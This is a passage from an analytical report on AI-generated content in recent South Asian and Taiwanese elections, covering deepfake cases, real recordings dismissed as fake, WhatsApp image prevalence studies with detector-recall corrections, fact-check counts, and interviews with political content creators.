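ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections* reported that AI-generated audio was more common than video. Shirin Anlen of the human rights group Witness considers audio the easiest kind of fake to make and the hardest to detect, according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. Some forgers combined AI audio with simpler methods. Days before Delhi voted in May 2024, two videos used fake graphics and the cloned voices of news anchors to show a local candidate ahead in the polls. Rebelo found that a Facebook page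 had paid up to 5,000 rupees, about $60, to promote each video.

The Indian fact-checkers' verdict on 2024 was soon out of date. Alt News' *Year in review* says Indian fact-checking outlets did not confront AI-generated misinformation "head on" until 2025.

Before Bangladesh's 2026 vote, fact-checkers told Prothom Alo, in *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more*, that realistic AI video was a growing danger. But most of the common tactics they listed were old, such as false captions, clipped statements, invented quotations and old footage presented as new. Fabricated quotations were the most common type of false election claim that nine organisations debunked between mid-November and mid-December 2025. At least seven politicians and other prominent people had cited fake photocards on talk shows.

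Global Voices considered AI more important, calling this Bangladesh's first "AI-saturated" election based on a study that found 72 cases. But 28 per cent of them were invented quotations, many on photocards edited with AI. Retyping the words on a copied photocard does not require AI, so the study's count probably includes some fabrications that ordinary editing could have produced just as well.

### Real recordings called fake

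The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. To show that a politician gained this benefit by calling a recording fake, an investigator needs evidence that the recording was genuine and that the denial helped the politician. In the best-known Indian case, there is only partial evidence that the recording was genuine.

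In April 2023, K. Annamalai, the BJP's leader in Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second clip in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister, seemed to accuse members of his own party, the DMK, of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called it "fabricated" and "machine-generated", and cited AI-made songs as proof that anyone could fake a voice. Three days after that denial, Annamalai released a clearer 56-second clip in which the speaker disparaged the DMK and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang".

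The news site Rest of World had both clips tested through Witness, which found three independent teams of analysts. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) sets out what each concluded:

| Team | Noisy 26-second clip | Clear 56-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive | Authentic, with 87 per cent confidence from its software |
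| University of Naples Federico II | First part matches his voice, then less so, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

The Naples team compared the clips with 50 minutes of clean audio from Thiagarajan's public speeches. Reality Defender noted that some words in the noisy clip were lost, as if a voice converter had failed to pronounce them, while the clear clip had the broken sentences and changes of emotion of real conversation. DeepMedia also argued that no system then available could easily produce English in that southern Indian accent so faithfully. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but would be much weaker now, because it depends on the limits of 2023 software.

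The tests therefore support the claim that Thiagarajan praised the BJP in private. They do not settle whether he made the far more serious accusation about $3.6 billion, because that was in the noisy clip. The Quint's *Blame it on AI* later reported that the analysts could not reach a conclusion about this clip, omitting the team that thought it was probably fake. The tests also could not show who recorded him or what he said before and after. If he benefited from calling the recordings fake, the benefit was limited, since he was no longer finance minister when Rest of World published the results.

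A case in Dhaka was much clearer. On 27 August 2025, police clashed with protesting engineering students, and a photograph spread of a deputy police commissioner, Masud Alam, grabbing a student's face. The Dhaka police said someone had made the picture with AI to confuse the public. *BUET student's face-grabbing photo not made with AI* (Islam, 2025) showed that it was real, based on confirmation from two photographers at the scene and the picture's metadata, the technical details that a camera stores with each picture. Bangladesh's newspaper editors also protested against the police claim (The Financial Express, *Editors' Council worried over police claim of 'AI' photo*, 2025).

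The photographers could vouch for their picture in public, but people who leak private recordings usually stay anonymous. After the first clip appeared, Thiagarajan wrote, "NEVER trust an Audio clip without an attributable source". This advice is sensible, but it also protects any politician whose critics are afraid to come forward. False denials are therefore likely to work best against leaked audio, which analysts also find hardest to test.

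In March 2024 Upendra Singh Rawat, a BJP member of parliament seeking re-election, said that an "objectionable" video of him was doctored, but he still gave up his candidacy. The Quint includes him in an article about real recordings dismissed as deepfakes, but cites no test of his video, so he may have been telling the truth. Politicians made similar excuses before the technology existed. In 2021 another BJP politician said that somebody had put his face on another man's body. Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, told The Quint that politicians had previously dismissed criticism as "propaganda" and then as "fake news".

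Generative AI lets a campaign prepare the excuse in advance. Jadoun told Index on Censorship that some teams had asked him for deliberately poor fakes of their own candidate, so that if a damaging real video came out, they could point to the fakes and say it was another one. He says he refused, and no investigator has yet documented a campaign in the region using such decoys.

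## Counts: how much content was AI-generated

A case report can show that a fake existed, and perhaps how many views it had, but not how many other fakes were circulating. To measure how common they were, researchers take a defined body of content, ideally a random sample, and work out what share of it is AI-generated, which they call the prevalence. Prevalence is especially hard to measure on WhatsApp, which featured in many of the forecasters' warnings, because the app is encrypted.

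### WhatsApp images in Uttar Pradesh

Because WhatsApp messages are encrypted, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) asked users to donate theirs for *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*. They recruited 3,547 users in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh, a north Indian state of more than 220 million people. A tool called WhatsApp Explorer removed identifying details and blurred faces on each participant's phone before sending anything to the researchers. Participants donated 5.5 million messages, including 2.1 million images, from roughly 6,500 groups, covering March to July 2024.

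The researchers drew a random tenth of the images, about 210,000. Gemma 3, an open Google model that can interpret pictures, flagged those that looked AI-generated. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked the flagged images, and human experts reviewed the 3,158 that remained. The experts confirmed 0.7 per cent of the sample, or about 1,470 images, as AI-generated, so they must have rejected more than half of the images they reviewed. Without the expert review, the figure would have been 1.5 per cent.

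*Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, by Nemani and Garimella, appears to describe the same donation drive with somewhat different figures. It also reports 5.5 million messages, but from 3,127 participants and 4,818 groups, between April and September 2024. The difference is unlikely to change the share of AI images much. Only about 10 per cent of the groups were explicitly political. The rest included family, work, religious and village council groups, so the data are closer to what ordinary people received than to what party workers sent one another.

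### Correcting for the images that the filters missed

The 0.7 per cent is too low, because some AI images got past the filters. The fraction of AI images that a detector finds is its recall. If a detector has a recall of 0.5, it finds half of them, and the true number is twice what it found. In general:

estimated prevalence = detected prevalence ÷ recall

Chauchard and Garimella identified 0.7 per cent of the images as AI-generated, and their estimate rises to about 1.1 per cent after correcting for those they missed. These figures imply a recall of about 0.64. In every 10,000 images, they found 70 that were AI-generated and missed about 40.

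They tested the first filter, Gemma, in two ways. First, they ran it on a benchmark of images already known to be real or AI-generated. Gemma detected 98 per cent of the images made with Stable Diffusion XL, but only 49 per cent of those made with FLUX.1, which produces more photorealistic images. Gemma is a general-purpose model that relies on what is visible in a picture, so AI images with fewer visible flaws are harder for it to detect. Second, they checked a sample of the images Gemma had discarded for AI images it had missed.

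The benchmark shows that the estimate depends heavily on which generators people used. If every AI image in the sample had come from Stable Diffusion XL, the true prevalence would be just above 0.7 per cent. If they had all been as hard to detect as FLUX.1's, it would be about 1.4 per cent. FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, after the election, so almost none of the campaign images can have come from it. The filter's score of 0.49 on FLUX.1 is more worrying for later elections, because the same filter would probably miss a large share of the AI images people now make.

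The corrected estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.8 per cent, which corresponds to a recall of about 0.78 to 0.39. The interval is wide partly because missed images are so rare. With 40 missed in every 10,000, a check of 1,000 discarded images would find about four on average, and finding two or seven instead would change the estimate substantially.

Even 1.1 per cent is a lower bound. The correction accounts for AI images that Gemma missed, but not for any that GPT-4o or the human experts wrongly rejected, and a good fake can also fool a person checking the discarded images. The blurring may have hidden evidence too. Face-swaps, the kind of deepfake people feared most, change little except the face, so the reviewers would have had trouble recognising them if they saw only blurred versions.

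Given these errors, a true prevalence of 2 per cent is quite possible, but 10 per cent, which would fit the prediction of a flood, is very hard to believe. It would mean that the whole process caught only seven of every 100 AI images, when Gemma caught 49 of every 100 from the hardest generator in the benchmark.

### What the images showed

Chauchard and Garimella class 67 per cent of the AI images as "phatic", meaning that they serve to keep people in touch rather than to inform them. Indian WhatsApp groups are full of good-morning pictures, festival wishes and images of gods, and people had started using AI to make them. Another 23 per cent were art or entertainment. Only 3.7 per cent were explicitly political and 3.1 per cent partisan. About 1 per cent were hate speech, which drew on familiar themes such as "love jihad", a conspiracy theory that Muslim men court Hindu women to convert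 them. Misinformation was rare, mostly quack health claims and idealised pictures of infrastructure.

Given these shares and the corrected prevalence, explicitly political AI images made up about 0.04 per cent of all images, or one in 2,500. If the partisan images are a separate group, the two groups together made up about one in 1,300 images.

The forecasters were worried about how much political content would be AI-generated, whereas 3.7 per cent is the share of AI-generated content that was political. Converting one into the other requires knowing what share of *all* images were political. If it was 5 per cent, for example, then between 0.8 and 1.5 per cent of political images were AI-generated. AI's share of political images would reach 10 per cent only if fewer than one image in a hundred was political, which seems unlikely during a general election.

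Of the about 45 partisan AI images, 84 per cent favoured the BJP, the governing party. With so few images, chance alone could have moved that percentage by about ten points in either direction, but the sample is large enough to show that the BJP benefited most. Chauchard and Garimella argue that AI was reproducing an advantage the party already had.

AI images were also about twice as common in religious groups and in BJP or Hindutva (Hindu nationalist) groups as expected from the mix of groups. This makes devotional and political images harder to separate than the percentages suggest. A picture of a muscular god with no caption counts as devotional, but Hindu nationalist organisations were using such pictures as propaganda long before AI. If politics is defined broadly, 3.7 per cent is therefore probably too low. A higher figure would not necessarily mean more deception, because viewers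 don't mistake a painting of a god for a photograph.

Judgements about misinformation and hate speech are also less certain than they look. Nemani and Garimella had at least three local people label each message in a set from WhatsApp. Agreement on most categories was only 0.3 to 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

WhatsApp labels a message "forwarded many times" once it has passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Only about 1 per cent of the messages in Nemani and Garimella's data had the label, and Chauchard and Garimella found that AI images were less likely to have it than other images. They suggest that people are less willing to forward images that look synthetic. The subject matter could also explain some of the difference, because most of the AI images were greetings and similar material, and people have little reason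 to forward a festival greeting after the festival.

### Why there were so few

Chauchard and Garimella offer several explanations. AI tools still took some effort to use. Cheapfakes cost less and were more persuasive, partly because viewers distrusted the glossy look of AI pictures. Parties with large distribution networks also had little need for a new way to produce content.

Effort and cost can explain why about 99 in 100 images were not AI-generated, but they don't explain as well why people who did use AI mostly made greetings. Unless the tool restricts political images, a picture of an opposition leader in an embarrassing place takes about as much work to generate as one of a god at sunrise. Low demand for new falsehoods fits this pattern better. Garimella, who studies WhatsApp at Rutgers University, told Context during the vote that fact-checkers had already dealt with 40 per cent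 of the viral content people were forwarding. If old falsehoods still circulate so well, people have little reason to make new ones.

All of this is interpretation, since the researchers had people's images but not their reasons for making them. Their warning that exaggerated fears of AI strengthen the liar's dividend is also interpretation. It may well be true, but counting images cannot test it.

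*Generative AI and Political Discourse*, a smaller study Garimella did before the election, had already made the argument about distribution networks. About 400 users from three villages in central and northern India donated data from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. Garimella examined by hand more than 2,000 items that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen were AI-generated. They included pictures of a futuristic building passed off as the new railway station in Ayodhya, an image of Modi's face described as a natural phenomenon in Fiji, and a lip-synced video of a muscular monk saying hateful things about Muslims.

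He explained this by saying that the BJP had spent a decade building a network to create and spread content on WhatsApp, so it didn't need AI to do so. He also thought AI might give newer parties a competitive edge. The later finding that most partisan AI images favoured the BJP shows no sign of such an edge, at least in Uttar Pradesh.

Tech Policy Press cites what seems to be a later version of the same study, with 500 users and 1,858 viral messages, of which 1 per cent contained AI content. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1.1 per cent for 2024 to show that nothing had changed, because the earlier sample contained only viral messages, of every kind, whereas the later one contained all images, viral or not. AI images were less likely to go viral in 2024, so a second sample of viral images might well have given a figure below 1.1 per cent.

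False content was far more common than AI content. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) reports that misinformation made up more than 25 per cent of 604 viral messages from a village in the Indian state of Jharkhand and 30 per cent of 177 from Indonesian university students. The samples are small and unusual. The 31 people in Jharkhand who donated their messages were all Hindu men aged 21 to 34, and viral messages are a tiny part of what people receive. Still, the results suggest that the assumption sceptics made in 2023, that people see very little false content compared with reliable news, may not hold for viral WhatsApp messages. By 2024, AI had added almost nothing to the misinformation in such messages.

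### Fact-checks, tip-offs and news reports

Several other counts from these elections are based on very different collections of material. Syed Nazakat, who coordinated Project Shakti, a Google-funded alliance of Indian fact-checkers and about 50 newsrooms, gave its result in an interview with Nyariki. *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) analysed the election fact-checks of the Indian site BOOM. *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024) described the WhatsApp tipline of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian service that checks recordings sent in by the public. *India*, from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), collected AI cases from the news. In Bangladesh, Bubun and Ayon followed a watchlist of Facebook accounts for The Daily Star.

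| Count | AI items | Drawn from | How an item got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauchard and Garimella | 0.7 per cent found, about 1.1 per cent estimated | About 210,000 images from WhatsApp groups | Random draw |
| Project Shakti, in Nyariki | 2 per cent | Over 6,600 fact-checks | A fact-checker chose to examine it |
| Jacob | 12 | 258 election fact-checks | BOOM chose to examine it |
| Raina | No figure given | Hundreds of audio and video files | Somebody suspected AI and sent it in |
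| DGAP | 62 cases | 1,536 news articles | A news outlet reported it |
| Bubun and Ayon | 97 | Posts by 615 Facebook pages, profiles and groups, total unknown | An account on the watchlist posted it and the reporters noticed |

Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading and may be false, so they don't count content such as AI greetings, and their figures cannot show how common AI content was overall. The figures are more useful for testing another part of the forecast, that deceptive deepfakes would make up much of the *false* election content. According to Shakti's and BOOM's figures, AI content made up between 2 and 5 per cent of what they checked in India in 2024. Old or unrelated pictures and videos that people had presented as new accounted for 43 per cent of the BOOM fact-checks.

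Not all of the 2 per cent was deceptive, because Nazakat said it included videos of dead politicians endorsing candidates. The total of 6,600 may also count some stories more than once, since the project translated and republished fact-checks in more than ten languages. *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) repeats the result as 2 per cent of "the content", which makes it sound like a share of everything that circulated rather than a share of fact-checks.

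The tipline is also selective because it invites people to send recordings they suspect are AI-generated, which should raise the AI share. But it probably misses the most convincing fakes, because people don't send in recordings that have completely fooled them. Raina told Context that people had mostly sent material manipulated by simple methods, though some of it had an element of AI.

The unit's labels make its results harder to compare with other counts. Raina describes many "cheapfakes" that used AI voices over ordinary footage. Under this report's definitions, an AI voice makes such a video synthetic, so two careful people could classify the same file differently.

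Dividing DGAP's 62 cases by its 1,536 articles gives a meaningless figure (4 per cent), because DGAP found the articles by searching for terms related to AI and elections, and several articles could describe the same case. DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative*, which explains the method, acknowledges that relying on the news favours large, well-publicised incidents.

A "case" can also be almost any size. The seven examples that Dhanuraj and colleagues list in their accompanying paper include one fake video of Ranveer Singh and Rathore's entire campaign of personalised calls and videos, which they say was meant to reach 1.2 million people. Only two of the seven, the Singh video and one that used a news anchor's cloned voice, were deceptive deepfakes. The others were parties' own publicity, including two AI news presenters, so the 62 cases are not all deceptions.

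The reporters Bubun and Ayon identified AI-made posts from only about 3 per cent of the accounts on their watchlist, which is few for accounts chosen as likely to spread harmful material. They confirmed the 97 items by eye and with DeepFake-O-Meter, a free detection tool, which rated 91 of them 88 to 99 per cent likely to be AI-made. They kept one image that scored only 31 per cent because it looked clearly AI-made to them. They did not estimate how many AI posts they had missed, and they warned that the 97 were not a full inventory. They found nine items in the first week and 33 in the last, so AI posts from these accounts probably increased as the vote approached.

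The same newspaper documented 220 cases of disinformation by party-aligned accounts that month, according to Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026). Bubun and Ayon classed 38 of their AI items as disinformation, but it is unclear whether the 220 cases include any of these. If they include all 38, AI accounted for about 17 per cent of the disinformation the newspaper found, several times the Indian fact-checkers' figures for 2024.

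Other Bangladeshi samples cannot be used to estimate how much content was AI-generated either. BanglaFact picked 71 AI items from July to September 2025 because they seemed likely to have political or social influence, and Islam and Abrar took their videos from pages already known to post AI content.

The measured share of AI-generated images depends on which images are counted. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a finding that roughly 12 per cent of the images in ordinary users' posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated. This is about eleven times the Uttar Pradesh estimate, but the American images came from public posts about an election, while the Indian ones included personal pictures of birthdays and temple visits. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of the difference in AI use between the two countries.

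### What a count of images leaves out

Uttar Pradesh is a single, mostly Hindi-speaking state. The results may not apply to Tamil Nadu, where the main parties competed using AI recreations of dead leaders, and are even less likely to apply to Pakistan or Indonesia. The sample also depends on who agreed to donate data, and people who ran a party's propaganda groups would have had good reasons to refuse.

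The larger gap is content other than still images. Of the 12 AI fakes that Jacob counted, nine were voice clones and three were deepfakes. One deepfake video appeared to show the Muslim politician Asaduddin Owaisi reciting a Hindu hymn, when he had really been talking about beef exports. A search of still images would have missed most, and perhaps all, of these fakes. Raina likewise saw more videos with synthetic soundtracks than full deepfakes, and noted that background music or noise makes AI speech harder for detection tools to identify.

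Video was also a large part of WhatsApp traffic. In a subset of the Uttar Pradesh data weighted towards viral messages, Nemani and Garimella counted 57,626 videos and 96,698 images. They found that political content was especially likely to be visual.

The 50 million cloned-voice calls would not appear in WhatsApp images either, nor would a personalised video that a party sent to one voter outside a group. AI-written text is even harder to count. Garimella found none in his 2023 sample, but he acknowledged that he might have been unable to recognise it. The Uttar Pradesh studies are therefore strong evidence that WhatsApp groups did not contain large numbers of AI images, but weak evidence about the form of AI that Indian campaigns bought in the largest quantities.

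The 2024 figures are also out of date. BOOM's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Misinformation Peaked In 2024* (2025) reported that 108 of the site's 1,291 fact-checks that year, or 8.35 per cent, concerned AI. Despite the earlier report's title, *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) counted more the following year: 219 out of 1,067, or 20.5 per cent. At Alt News, another Indian site, the count of AI-generated images or videos rose from seven in 2024 to 39 in 2025. In ten of the 39 cases, parties, politicians or news media had presented the content as real.

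Comparing one organisation's counts from one year to the next is safer than comparing them with another organisation's, because newsrooms' habits differ more from each other than one newsroom's habits change in a year. A real increase in AI content is the most likely explanation for the rise in AI fact-checks, since BOOM's doubled while its total number of fact-checks fell, and Alt News saw an even steeper rise. But both sites may also have been looking harder for AI by 2025, and much of what BOOM checks has nothing to do with elections. In 2024, 14 of its AI fact-checks were about investment scams and 12 were about the national election.

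No one knows how much AI-generated content has grown as a share of everything people see. Nobody seems to have published a random sample of content from Bangladesh's 2026 campaign or India's state elections that year. Video generators were much better by then, and AI content would have been harder to detect with the filter that missed half of FLUX.1's pictures.

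## Interviews with the people who made and checked the content

Daepp and colleagues asked people who made the content and people who checked it why Indian campaigns, which had cheap tools for faking voices and faces, used them so little for lying. Counts of WhatsApp images cannot explain this. They concluded from the interviews that Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade voters rather than deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious because hiding it was risky.

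### The interviews

The team held 55 interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, and recorded 64 hours of conversation. They worked in Taiwan from 20 December 2023 to 19 January 2024, around the 13 January election, and spoke to "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and people in national security. They arrived in India on 3 June 2024, two days after voting ended, and spent a week each in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai. In India they also interviewed creators, including political consultants, influencers, advertisers and founders of AI companies.

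The researchers began with people whom experts or earlier contacts had suggested, asked them for further names, and stopped when new interviews added little. This is a normal way to study a trade that has no membership list. But the sample depends on personal connections, and consultants are unlikely to refer a researcher to the colleagues with the worst practices.

The lead researcher read a fifth of the interviews, drew up more than 100 labels for what people had said, reduced them to five themes and applied those to all the interviews. Having one person do this kept the labels consistent, but there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed. She is neither Taiwanese nor Indian, so she consulted colleagues who are. The team also asked interviewees to review their quotations before publication.

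### Persuasion in plain sight

Nilesh Christopher, a journalist who covered AI in the Indian election, told the team that he saw voter outreach and political memes rather than the "scorched earth future" everybody had expected for deepfakes.

Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making a flattering AI image of a candidate. "We purposefully made it more cartoony", he said, so that viewers would know it was not real. He thought people who take in the message don't care whether the picture is real. The aim was to fix an impression of the candidate early, because that impression shapes how people interpret later news.

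Party staff in Bihar worked in a similar way before the state's 2025 election. BOOM describes an in-house team at the Janata Dal (United) that used free tools to make cartoons of the party's own version of Chacha Chaudhary, a comic-book hero. The team had seven or eight video editors and 100 social media staff. It estimated that its memes and animated advertisements reached nearly 70 million people a month. That is almost the number of voters in the state, so the estimate is probably much too high.

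In Taiwan, by contrast, defenders described *distortion*, which means drowning out some stories and amplifying others. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared it to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with so many requests that real visitors cannot get through. When a mistranslated government alert reported a missile instead of a satellite, a flurry of posts varied using AI followed.

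This difference may reflect who was interviewed rather than how the two countries differ. The Indian creators were describing their own motives, while the Taiwanese defenders were describing their opponents'. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, and the people behind those posts might also have called their work persuasion.

Outlook Business' *Deepfake Elections*, published during the state election campaigns of November 2023, gives a less flattering account of the Indian trade. The magazine spoke to almost a dozen people at political consultancies, and those it quoted asked for anonymity. One, working on the Telangana election, said he had used a deepfake against an opponent the week before and that nobody would expose the practice because "everyone's hands are dirty". Another described morphed images of female politicians drinking alcohol.

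This is the best reason to doubt that creators in general had little interest in deceiving anyone. Daepp and colleagues offered anonymity, but people who agree to a recorded interview about their work, and whose friends recommend them for it, may well be more scrupulous than most. The anonymous consultants are not a representative sample either, and they had an incentive to exaggerate their influence. The accounts could also differ partly because of timing. A fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal that same November, and Jadoun told Daepp and colleagues that the coverage had made him stop creating for a while. Some of the caution the researchers recorded in June 2024 may have developed only in the preceding months.

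Many clients did want deception. New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India’s Elections* puts the number of requests Jadoun refused at 50 to 70, which differs again from his other counts. The number is unreliable, but the requests are still evidence of demand for deception. The finding about persuasion therefore fits the makers who spoke to the researchers better than the people who hired them.

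### What held creators back, and whom it did not

Interviewees repeatedly mentioned fear of prosecution. One influencer said an arrest had made him more careful about the accuracy of his posts, and several founders of AI companies had turned down work for legal reasons. Jadoun began putting a visible watermark on his content. In India a misleading portrayal can lead to a defamation charge, so creators made their use of AI obvious partly to protect themselves.

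This fear does little to restrain people whom the police cannot identify or who work from another country. It also depends on whom the police choose to pursue. Shukla reports that after the edited video of Amit Shah in 2024, police arrested one person from the Congress party and one from the opposition Aam Aadmi Party. OECD's *Man Arrested in Bihar for Circulating AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of National Leaders* (2026) records a man's arrest over fakes of the prime minister and the president. Creators who work for the governing party may reasonably worry less. When the Election Commission asked parties in January 2025 to label AI content, it mentioned no violations by any party, although Waghre points out that examples were already public.

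The risk to their reputation restrained people who got work through their name or a long-standing pseudonym. Balram Vishwakarma, who founded a social media marketing company after building a successful Instagram page, said the industry was so small that he would get no more work if others caught him doing something shady. Owners of anonymous accounts have much less to lose, because they can delete old posts, change the account's name and sell it with its audience to someone else. One interviewee hired an operation to post comments for her, then found that its accounts had previously posted for the party she opposed.

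The Caravan's *Inside the shadowy world of political content propagation*, published in December 2026, describes a Facebook page called UP Ka Report Card, which has 2.6 million followers. The page promotes Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, and attacks his rival Akhilesh Yadav. One AI video shows Yadav as a pole dancer, and another shows him in an invented meeting, telling officials to concentrate on freeing "terrorist brothers" from prison. The page has spent more than 300,000 rupees on nearly 150 political advertisements since late August. The Caravan links it to a network of pages connected with a private firm, though voters see only the page's name.

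Such a page is known for insulting Yadav, so another insult does not hurt its reputation with its followers. The same may be true of parties. In *Inside an IT cell just for Gen Z*, published in October 2026, Mehrotra reported that the BJP's official accounts had published AI-generated templates targeting female politicians. Parties can also avoid direct links to worse material. Jadoun told Index on Censorship that parties did not approach him directly but sent their PR agencies and consultants.

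The last restraint is that a fake has to fit what people already believe. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recognised a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party as fake because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry. Most voters know less about American politics than Chiu does, but they also compare a surprising clip with what they know and what others say about it.

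This works badly when events move quickly and nobody yet knows what is true. Daepp and colleagues found that deepfakes clustered in such periods, including border skirmishes and the media blackout before a vote. It also fails when the lie is ordinary, such as a candidate's supposed late withdrawal in Bangladesh or an invented fruit seller's complaint. Anonymous operators can also try many messages and keep the ones that spread.

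### What the word "deepfake" hides

Fact-checkers in both places had prepared mainly for deceptive deepfakes, by training the public to spot them and buying or building detection software. Daepp and colleagues argue that the word "deepfake" drew attention away from other uses of generative AI.

One use of AI is mass posting with varied wording, called "AIPasta". Campaigns used to have many accounts copy and paste the same message. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT produces a wider variety of captions than a hired writer, which helps campaigns get a hashtag trending. The variety also makes coordinated posting harder for people and software to notice. AI replaced the caption writers, but Indian operators still paid people to post because labour was cheap.

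The harm resembles that of Bangladesh's invented voters. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see posts as a sign of real consensus when AI had varied the wording than when the posts were copies. Each post might contain only an opinion, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct.

They call a second use "precision propaganda", in which some Indian creators used stock footage and AI to adapt videos to the caste and occupation of the intended audience. The study does not measure how often this happened or whether it worked. Its example is a globally viral AI image that someone altered to highlight events of concern to Indians, which is much less precise than the name suggests.

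Campaigns already had a way to deliver tailored messages. Consultants told Outlook Business that campaigns had sorted WhatsApp groups by demographics and even by how gullible the members seemed. Control of a rural group with 250 members cost about 5,000 rupees, or 20 rupees a person. At that price, a group could easily cost more than a video made for it, which supports the sceptics' point that distribution is the main expense. Once a campaign has paid for the groups, AI makes it cheaper to give each one its own video.

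The third use is translation. Shrivastav, who comes from northern India, hired local staff in other parts of the country who used ChatGPT on their phones to translate what people were saying into English. The English was broken but good enough, and he felt he could now work anywhere in the country. Voters would never see this use of AI, so labels and deepfake detectors would not affect it. In Taiwan, people could often recognize foreign propaganda by its clumsy conversion from the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, and better translation removes that clue.

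Video also makes the checkers' work harder. Consultants could now turn a text message into a clip by typing a description. Most fact-checking organisations still published written articles, and few of the defenders in the study were active on short-video apps.

### Hard cases for the four cells

During the 2024 campaign, Modi shared an AI meme of himself dancing to a Bengali song and wrote, "I also enjoyed seeing myself dance", according to New Lines Magazine. He had not commissioned it. The meme can still count as a soft fake in the four-cell scheme, because it is obviously fake and flattering, and that category doesn't require the subject's permission. But the same clip could be good publicity when Modi posts it and mockery when an opponent does, so its classification depends on who shares it as well as what it shows.

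The typology has no separate category for a hidden, flattering fake that nobody authorised, as the clips of Indonesian candidates speaking Arabic may have been. Such a fake doesn't count as a deepfake either, because Daepp and colleagues use that word only for portrayals that are both hidden and derogatory.

That definition also fits some of the most dangerous fakes poorly. A fake video of Beauty Begum withdrawing from an election doesn't insult her, and a cloned Imran Khan calling for a boycott doesn't insult him, but both deceive voters and harm the person they imitate. It would be better to judge a fake by whom it harms than by whether it is rude.

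The scheme doesn't account for consent, which is a problem when the leader depicted is dead. A clearly labelled AI likeness of Karunanidhi counts as a soft fake whether or not he agreed to it. In September 2025 the Congress party's Bihar unit posted a 36-second AI video in which Modi's late mother, Heeraben, appears to him in a dream and scolds him for using her name. Few viewers could have mistaken the video for a recording, but it doesn't fit neatly into either the promotional or the derogatory row, because it attacks Modi while presenting his mother as wise. The Congress spokesman Pawan Khera defended it by asking what was disrespectful about a mother trying to educate her son, according to Deccan Herald's *Patna High Court directs Congress to take off AI-generated video*.

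The Patna High Court ordered Congress to remove its AI clip about Prime Minister Modi and his late mother, citing privacy and human dignity, Deccan Herald reported. Neither ground depends on whether anyone was deceived. BOOM's *FIR Filed Against Congress for AI Clip on PM Modi, Late Mother* reports that Delhi police had also opened a case, including for forgery and defamation, after a BJP official complained. Making the use of AI obvious may lower the legal risk, as the creators hoped, but it does not remove it.

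A more useful classification would need more than a four-cell table, because it would record separately whether viewers can tell that AI was involved, whether the person shown agreed, and who stands to lose.

### Restraint or weak tools?

DataLEADS, the Indian media organisation headed by Syed Nazakat of Project Shakti, attributes the shortage of deepfakes to other causes: the limits of the available tools, the cost of sophisticated fakes and India's many languages (*Deepfakes during elections*, Forum on Information and Democracy, 2024). Most tools worked only in English and Hindi, and a forger had to reproduce a regional accent and local manners.

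The argument that cost limited the use of AI is weak for simple fakes. Jadoun told Shukla that a face-swap that once took seven days now needed one photograph, less than three minutes and under $5. The argument that language limited it is stronger, though the BJP's dubbed speeches show that a well-funded campaign could already manage several regional languages.

Daepp and colleagues' best evidence that social restraint kept political deepfakes rare is that sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements spread widely. Scammers are already breaking the law and don't need a good reputation, so neither concern restrains them. But the tools may still have been good enough for fraud and too poor for politics. A scam needs to fool only a few gullible people, and the researchers themselves suggest that an unconvincing fake may help by putting everyone else off. A political fake has to survive rivals who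 want to expose it, so it may need better tools.

They also report that Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs after the company began charging a dollar a month. They think this was because payment tied each clone to an identifiable person. That is plausible, but even a small fee puts off casual users, and others may have moved to free software.

*Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026), based on 93 interviews in India and five other countries, also supports the social explanation. The researchers found that local political, economic and social conditions shaped the use of AI more than its technical capacities did. They are less reassuring about the result, because they think political elites are using AI to consolidate their power.

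Aroon Deep, a technology journalist at The Hindu, suggested to New Lines Magazine that parties were running pilots in some constituencies to see how the technology worked. If so, they were holding back partly because they were still testing it, and their restraint would not last.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. Daepp and colleagues expect social and technical restraints together to keep political deepfakes largely in check, while DataLEADS expects more of them as tools get cheaper and learn regional languages. Later evidence somewhat supports DataLEADS's forecast. BOOM's AI-related fact-checks rose in 2025, and Outlook India reports that BOOM also identified coordinated deepfake campaigns against public figures and institutions as a major trend. Neither finding is limited to elections, so they test the forecasts only imperfectly.

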